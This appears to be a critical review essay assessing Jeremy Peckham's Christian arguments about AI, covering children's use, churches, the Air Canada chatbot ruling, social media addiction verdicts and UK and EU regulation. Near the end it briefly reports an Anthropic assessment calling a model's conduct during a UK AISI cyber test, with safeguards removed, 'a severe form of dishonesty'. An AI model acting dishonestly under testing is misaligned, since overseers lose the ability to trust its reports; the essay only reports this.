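Peckham wrongly credits the London School of Economics with a survey in which 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI tools and 58% said that AI made their lives better. The figures come from a British poll of 2,000 young people for Safer Internet Day (Cawthorne, 2026, *Almost all young Brits use AI*). They also cover much more than chatbots. Nominet found that 69% used voice assistants at least once a week, but only about 30% used stand-alone services such as ChatGPT that often.

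The report that Peckham meant to cite is less alarming. EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed 244 teenagers. Most use of generative AI was for schoolwork and practical tasks. Only 15% said they used it for advice on health and fitness, or to share worries and get support. But some of the teenagers interviewed described turning to chatbots when they were lonely or anxious.

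Others said they avoided or limited AI because they feared losing skills or felt that using it was cheating. Peckham could have used this to support his case, since these teenagers had reached the same worry without his theology. Some children preferred guidance on using AI for homework to a ban. Peckham quotes Mariya Stoilova, who co-wrote the report, making the same point, and adds that adults must also set an example. A survey of children's AI use can't show how it affects them, but these findings fit his advice about guidance better than his claims about addiction.

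On learning, Peckham relies on *A new direction for students in an AI world*, a January 2026 report by Mary Burns and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He describes it as a survey of AI in schools across 50 countries, and quotes its conclusion that AI, "used liberally", is a "cognitive surrogate" that diminishes children's development. That conclusion applies only to heavy use. He also quotes a student who said of AI, "it's easy, you don't have to use your brain". The remark helps explain why students are tempted to use AI, but it doesn't measure how much children lose or which uses harm them most. As Peckham quotes it, the report supports limits on AI in the classroom, but it would also support tools that make pupils attempt a problem before they see an answer.

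His other evidence on learning is a study comparing handwriting with typing. Ruud van der Weel and Audrey van der Meer recorded brain activity and found that handwriting, unlike typing, produced patterns of connectivity that they link to learning and memory. Brain activity is indirect evidence of learning, and the study concerns typing, which long predates AI. Still, it fits his broader view that seemingly pointless effort may be useful.

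### What he asks of churches

Peckham thinks churches should show others a different way to live. He pictures communities that meet in person, with relationships "built on love not likes". He wants a church to ask its members to write devotionals and make graphics instead of generating them with ChatGPT or the image tool Midjourney. He thinks Christians should look for truth by reading and discussing the Bible together, and learn about the world from reliable news and conversation with trusted friends.

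The request about graphics is more persuasive than it may sound. When a teenager in the congregation draws an image for a sermon series, she contributes something, and the person who asked her notices that she can draw. This matters more than the image itself, even though Midjourney would probably make a more polished one. Peckham's argument is weaker where nobody wants the job, since a church of 20 people that generates a poster for its harvest supper may not be sidelining anyone.

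Peckham also opposes handing evangelism or counselling to an anonymous chatbot. In *AI, humanity and Christian ministry*, he points out that Jesus could have shown himself to the whole world but kept largely to Galilee. This example supports personal ministry but doesn't rule out other kinds. Paul wrote to churches he couldn't visit, and Christians treat those letters as Scripture. Peckham's better objection is that nobody is accountable for a chatbot's words, whereas the Romans knew that Paul had written to them.

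He doesn't object to technology in church as such. He serves on his congregation's tech team, according to Christ Over All's *Jeremy Peckham*, and he teaches a small-group Bible course by video. IVP's *AI: Human friend or foe?* describes the course, which has ten-minute introductory films and study materials with discussion questions. The format follows his advice quite well, because the video gives the group a teacher it couldn't otherwise have and the members then have to talk to one another.

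### Christians who want more AI in ministry

Many church leaders have already gone further than Peckham would like. Anderson reports that the 2025 survey on sermon preparation, State of AI in the Church, also found that most leaders thought AI could be beneficial. Some were still working through the ethics.

Todd Korpi, who wrote *AI Goes to Church*, gave a talk for leaders like these, pastors and campus ministers (Korpi, 2026, in *AI x Responsibility*). According to its programme, the talk would explore how AI can serve ministry practically, with "spiritual guardrails", and would mention sermon preparation, student engagement and administration. In a recording from Upper House, apparently of the same talk, the speaker recalls planting a church with his wife and finding that Sundays come round "with an alarming regularity". He insists that AI is a subject for theological reflection as well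 as productivity, because it raises the question of how to be human and Christian.

Peckham would agree with that last point, but he and Korpi start from different questions. Korpi asks how AI can safely help with the work a pastor has to do, whereas Peckham asks why the pastor would use AI at all. Korpi takes tiredness and lack of time seriously, which Peckham rarely does when he writes about convenience. The danger of Korpi's approach is that a pastor who starts by looking for help from AI will find it for every task, including those he ought to do himself.

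Other Christians offer ways to tell those tasks apart. In The Gospel Coalition's *How should churches use AI*, Michael Graham and Keith Plummer, who both work on faith and culture, distinguish toil from truly human labour. They say Christians should never hand to machines what God made people to need from one another. In its *AI Toolkit*, the British Christian charity CARE welcomes new technology as part of the task God gave humanity at creation, but warns Christians not to put their hope in it and urges them to invest in face-to-face friendships.

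Graham and Plummer's distinction would help Peckham narrow his objection to machines doing "cognitive and creative" work. Drawing up the rota for the coffee team takes thought, but it is mostly toil, and few volunteers would miss it. Ringing someone who has stopped coming to church is also a chore in a busy week, and an AI system could send a kind message in seconds. But Peckham would want a church member to make that call, and Graham and Plummer's principle supports the same conclusion.

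## What he asks of governments and AI developers

Peckham's public demands start from his view that only people can be responsible for what machines do. In 2023 he complained that people "hand over moral agency" to self-driving cars, but in 2024 he wrote that nobody can delegate moral agency to a machine. These views are consistent if people hand over the decision but remain responsible for it. A car may determine when to brake, but a person or a company is responsible for the collision. The same reasoning would apply to an army whose weapons select their own targets.

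### The Air Canada chatbot

The airline in Peckham's example of bereavement travel was Air Canada, not "Canadian Airlines", and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, not a judge. As the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot while booking flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the same website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund.

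Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

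Rivers decided this by treating the chatbot as part of the website, which required no theory of moral agency. The case is weak evidence for Peckham's other point, that generative AI tends to produce plausible falsehoods, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used and Moffatt consulted it before ChatGPT came out. A scripted chatbot could have given the same wrong answer.

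Moffatt's case was also easy because it involved one company and one careless mistake. A self-driving car has a manufacturer, an owner and perhaps a software supplier, and the principle that humans are responsible doesn't settle which of them should pay. Moffatt won by showing negligence, but if everyone involved with a car took reasonable care and it still killed a pedestrian, a court might find nobody negligent. Peckham's principle rules out blaming the car, but legislators would still have to decide who compensates the family.

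American evangelicals had already taken a similar position. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed a statement of principles from the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). The statement's third article says that people cannot and should not cede moral accountability to any AI, and that God will judge humanity for its own actions and for those of the tools it creates.

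The signatories also deny "that AI will make us more or less human", whereas Peckham warns that some uses dumb down what it means to be human. The distinction between having God's image and reflecting it resolves part of this disagreement, but the rest could affect which laws each side wants. Someone who thinks AI can't diminish anybody may be content with rules against misuse, while Peckham has reason to want limits on products that weaken people who use them as intended.

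### What developers should do

Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the 2019 statement before publication, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development. Peckham says much more about this. He thinks companies such as Google and Meta design their platforms to appeal to vices, because they make money by holding people's attention, profiling them and selling advertisers access to them.

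In his article for Christ Over All, Peckham asks his fellow developers to be cautious about building applications "because we can". Once a technology is available, he says, people will be drawn to it and shaped by it. He rejects Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and wants developers to assist people instead of racing to replicate them.

These requests are modest, and Peckham doesn't say what a cautious developer should check before a release or what result should stop it. He could ask developers to assess a product against his six areas before releasing it, as he asks users to do afterwards. Unlike a single user, a company can measure whether thousands of people find its chatbot harder to stop using after a month, and it can then change the design for all of them.

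Developers have the reasonable excuse that a rival will build whatever they refuse to build. Peckham knows about this pressure, since he describes Western countries as in an AI arms race with China. An appeal to conscience may persuade a Christian engineer to turn down a project, but it won't do much to stop a rival from building it.

### The rulings on social media

Peckham's most specific demand is that companies stop designing products to be addictive. He compares social media with gambling, where unpredictable rewards keep people trying for the next one. His June 2026 article opens with two American cases as evidence that companies deliberately make their products addictive.

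His account of the first is accurate. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent. The jurors concluded that the companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The case concerned one woman, then aged 20, who said that becoming addicted as a child had worsened her mental health. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the damages as $3 million in compensation, plus $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

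Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because a 1996 American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Peckham gets the second case wrong when he says courts found against Meta in "38 class action lawsuits" about social media and AI chatbots. He seems to mean a verdict in New Mexico the day before the Los Angeles one. According to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026), the state itself brought the claims under its Unfair Practices Act, and the jury ordered $375 million in penalties. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's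 inexperience. The verdict therefore concerns deception and child safety more than addiction.

In August, after Peckham's article appeared, the New Mexico judge added a $567 million penalty and ordered Meta to change its platforms for children in the state. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, list a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, restrictions on AI chatbots, and mandatory warnings. The limit allows about three hours a day, which Peckham would probably consider too lenient. The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms because Meta's competitors also use them, and he thought restricting only Meta would harm it. Meta said it would appeal.

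That reasoning is a good argument for legislation. A law can bind a whole industry, whereas a court can usually change only the conduct of the company in front of it. Settlements make the courts even less useful. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, and that Snap, TikTok and YouTube have settled several cases before a jury could decide them. The law professor Carolina Rossini told Bansal that settlements neither admit liability nor set a precedent.

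Peckham needs a further argument to extend his case from social media to chatbots. He quotes the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which called the spread of AI "habit formation at an unprecedented scale", but people form habits around anything useful, including washing machines. The incentives also differ. A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer people use it, while a company that charges a monthly fee for a chatbot mainly needs customers to renew. Flattery may help with renewals, so his worry is still reasonable, but the Los Angeles verdict doesn't establish it.

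### Too little regulation, or the wrong kind

In the same article Peckham calls the UK government slow and reluctant to regulate. He thinks ministers mean market adoption when they talk about protecting innovation, and he complains that the government's relationship with the big AI companies is "too cosy". He also wants regulation for an economic reason. Citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he argues that workers shared in the gains of the Industrial Revolution only because ordinary people and governments insisted on it.

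But in 2023 Peckham warned that legislation could become a "sticking plaster" with its own side effects. His main example was the Online Safety Bill, which became law later that year. He objected that it left platforms to decide which legal content was harmful and then required them to enforce their own standards. Since no company can pay people to read everything, he expected platforms to use automatic filters that would, as a precaution, remove lawful speech, including some Christian views on gender.

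His other example was client-side scanning. Encrypted messaging prevents anyone from reading a message as it travels between two phones. Scanning software on the sender's phone would check the message before it is encrypted, which leaves the encryption intact but defeats much of its purpose. Peckham cites researchers at Imperial College who showed that such software could also search for wanted individuals. This is his better example, because a government that has installed a scanner to find one kind of material can make it look for other kinds without the phone's owner knowing.

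He goes too far when he calls such laws a possible "backdoor for digital totalitarianism". A parliament can amend a bad law about online speech, and the people it affects can campaign against it. But his fear has a theological basis, since he thinks people must be free to love and obey God, and a practical one, since churches now do much of their communication online.

Peckham would rather tackle what he sees as the source of the problem, the exchange of free services for personal data. Unless somebody challenges that business model, he says, "the battle is likely to remain lost". The 2019 statement gives him some support against the obvious defence that people agreed to the terms, because it denies that even informed consent justifies every use of personal data.

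He doesn't say what form the challenge would take. Governments could ban targeted advertising, tax it or require companies to offer a paid version without tracking. Each option has drawbacks, and a search engine fee would burden poor families. The change also wouldn't solve everything he worries about, since a chatbot without adverts can still flatter its user or write a minister's sermon.

### Whether his two complaints fit together

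Peckham can consistently say both that governments regulate too little and that their laws threaten freedom, as long as the two complaints are about different kinds of regulation. Banning infinite scroll or the sale of children's data does not require anyone to judge what a user has written. His position would be clearer if he said outright that governments should be strict about design and data but cautious about speech.

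Protecting children is harder to fit into that position, because a platform can't treat children differently without knowing which users are children. Many of the New Mexico judge's measures depend on better age checks, but federal privacy law stops him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13 for that purpose. Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Huamani and Schuettler that companies can verify age while protecting privacy, "but it is not easy". Peckham needs to say how much privacy adults should give up so that platforms can identify children.

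On 15 June 2026, two days before Peckham's complaint about slow regulation appeared, the British government announced that it would block social media platforms from serving under-16s (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ministers also planned curbs on chatbots and on contact with strangers in games. Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible, told the Commons about the next steps in September (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The government's *Fact sheet* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) includes the question of whether all adults will have to prove their age.

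The ban makes it harder to call the government reluctant, though it may still be late. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both use them for companionship. The ban might also be a sticking plaster by Peckham's own standard, because keeping a 15-year-old off a platform does not in itself change how the platform treats her when she turns 16.

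The European Union has more power over AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). Peckham credits the EU with trying to regulate systems that check credit or sift job applications. But his complaint about lateness is fair here, because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, the category that covers these uses, until December 2027 at the earliest ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

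Christ Over All's 2024 podcast with Peckham and Daniel Cochrane has segments on "brakes, limits, and counterweights" and on policymakers. Its published outline doesn't attribute a view to either man, so Peckham's articles are a more reliable source for what he wants.

### Present harms and future risks

Peckham also thinks governments have focused on the wrong dangers. Britain hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, and both Britain and the United States then set up AI Safety Institutes. He says these institutes pay too much attention to future risks, which he once called "imagined", and too little to the way AI is shaping people now. He also thinks they neglect minorities' concerns about biased data, privacy and unjust automated decisions. He finds it ironic that the leaders of AI companies warn of threats to humanity's existence while continuing to build the technology, and he says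 these leaders have set the agenda.

He has pursued this complaint through the AI Faith and Civil Society Commission, which brings religious and voluntary organisations into discussions of AI policy. The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace launched the commission in London in December 2023 with support from the Good Faith Partnership, a British consultancy. Shehadi reports in *Faith initiative backed by Abu Dhabi peace forum aims to shape AI* that one of the commission's aims was to stop technology companies steering discussion towards existential risk while they raced ahead. Peckham said at the launch that "we need to change the narrative", and by April 2025 the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation listed him as a Commissioner.

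Other members were less dismissive of the government's approach. They welcomed the new institute but objected that the summit had included almost nobody from civil society. This is a better complaint than Peckham's, because they wanted more people in the discussion without assuming that the future risks are imaginary.

That assumption was easier to make while Peckham could deny that machines had any intelligence. Claude has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that AI can succeed where experts had failed. A proof doesn't make a system dangerous, but it is a good reason to find out what else such systems can do before they are widely used.

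Peckham's complaint that governments regulate too late also counts against him. To act sooner, they need people who study a danger before it has done much harm, when it still looks like a future risk. One of the Commission's backers, Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, secretary general of the Abu Dhabi forum, was already thinking about security. He told Shehadi that the forum's work with others could help keep extremists from co-opting AI.

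The institute has also studied AI's ability to change people's minds, a subject close to Peckham's own concerns. With researchers at Oxford, it found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations (Hackenburg and colleagues, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", June 2026).

Peckham could still say that these bodies rarely study how years of ordinary use affect a person's character. He could also accept the security findings without weakening his case. They are the best available illustration of his warning about building things because we can, and they test his view of responsibility. In "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026), Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". On Peckham's account, only people can be guilty of dishonesty, so he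 would ask what Anthropic did in training the model and what the institute did in removing its safeguards.

### Evangelicals for and against regulation

John Avery, a lawyer and Baptist in the Washington area, shares Peckham's fear for free speech but not his wish for more regulation. In *Never Let a Crisis Go to Waste*, he argues that officials use fear of AI to increase their own power. Christ Over All published the essay in May 2024, on the same day as Peckham's podcast.

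Avery mainly criticized President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. He thought that rules against "bias" in training data would let the state decide which views a chatbot could express. He trusts competition more, and points out that Google lost a large amount of market value after its Gemini chatbot made embarrassing errors. He adds that governments, unlike companies, can put people in prison.

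Competition punishes errors that customers notice and dislike, but Peckham worries about products that customers like, and the market rewards companies for what he objects to in them. Avery also calls AI a tool that people can use for good or evil, so he has less reason than Peckham to look for harm in its design.

The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, comes closer to Peckham's double suspicion. It has published an argument that concentrated technological power may be the central problem, whichever elites hold it, with a comparison to the golden image that Nebuchadnezzar ordered his subjects to worship. Breaking up that power would suit Peckham, who complains that a few companies buy up the best talent and technology, but only governments are strong enough to do it.

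Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, is more comfortable with state regulation. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, an op-ed for the Wall Street Journal, he argues that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". He doesn't expect the market alone to protect children, truth or human dignity. He has joined leaders of other faiths in a statement setting out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity.

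Kim and Peckham both start from the image of God. Kim says that ancient kings claimed to be images of a god, and that Genesis extended this royal dignity to everyone, including slaves. He concludes that all people have equal worth, which people of many beliefs already accept as a basis for law. Peckham instead concludes that people have a duty to reflect God's character, which a government can't reasonably impose on citizens who don't believe in God.

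### Persuading people who don't share his faith

In her review for AI and Faith, Acatrinei advises beginning with the problems and bringing in the image of God as a response. This advice matters more for Peckham's public demands than for his guidance to Christians. A church member may accept a limit because it helps her to become more like Christ, but a member of parliament has to defend it to voters who are Muslim, Hindu or of no religion.

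Most of what Peckham asks of governments would still hold after this change of order. Rivers held Air Canada responsible without mentioning God, and the Los Angeles jurors condemned addictive design without needing a doctrine of sin. A representative of Humanists UK took part in the Commission's launch and raised practical worries about jobs and the treatment of content moderators in developing countries.

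Peckham's most distinctive demand would not persuade a secular government. Suppose a healthy adult happily lets AI do his writing, and nobody has deceived him or taken his data. Peckham thinks the man is neglecting a duty to God. A secular government might warn him that he could lose a skill, or keep such tools out of primary schools, but it would have little reason to stop him.
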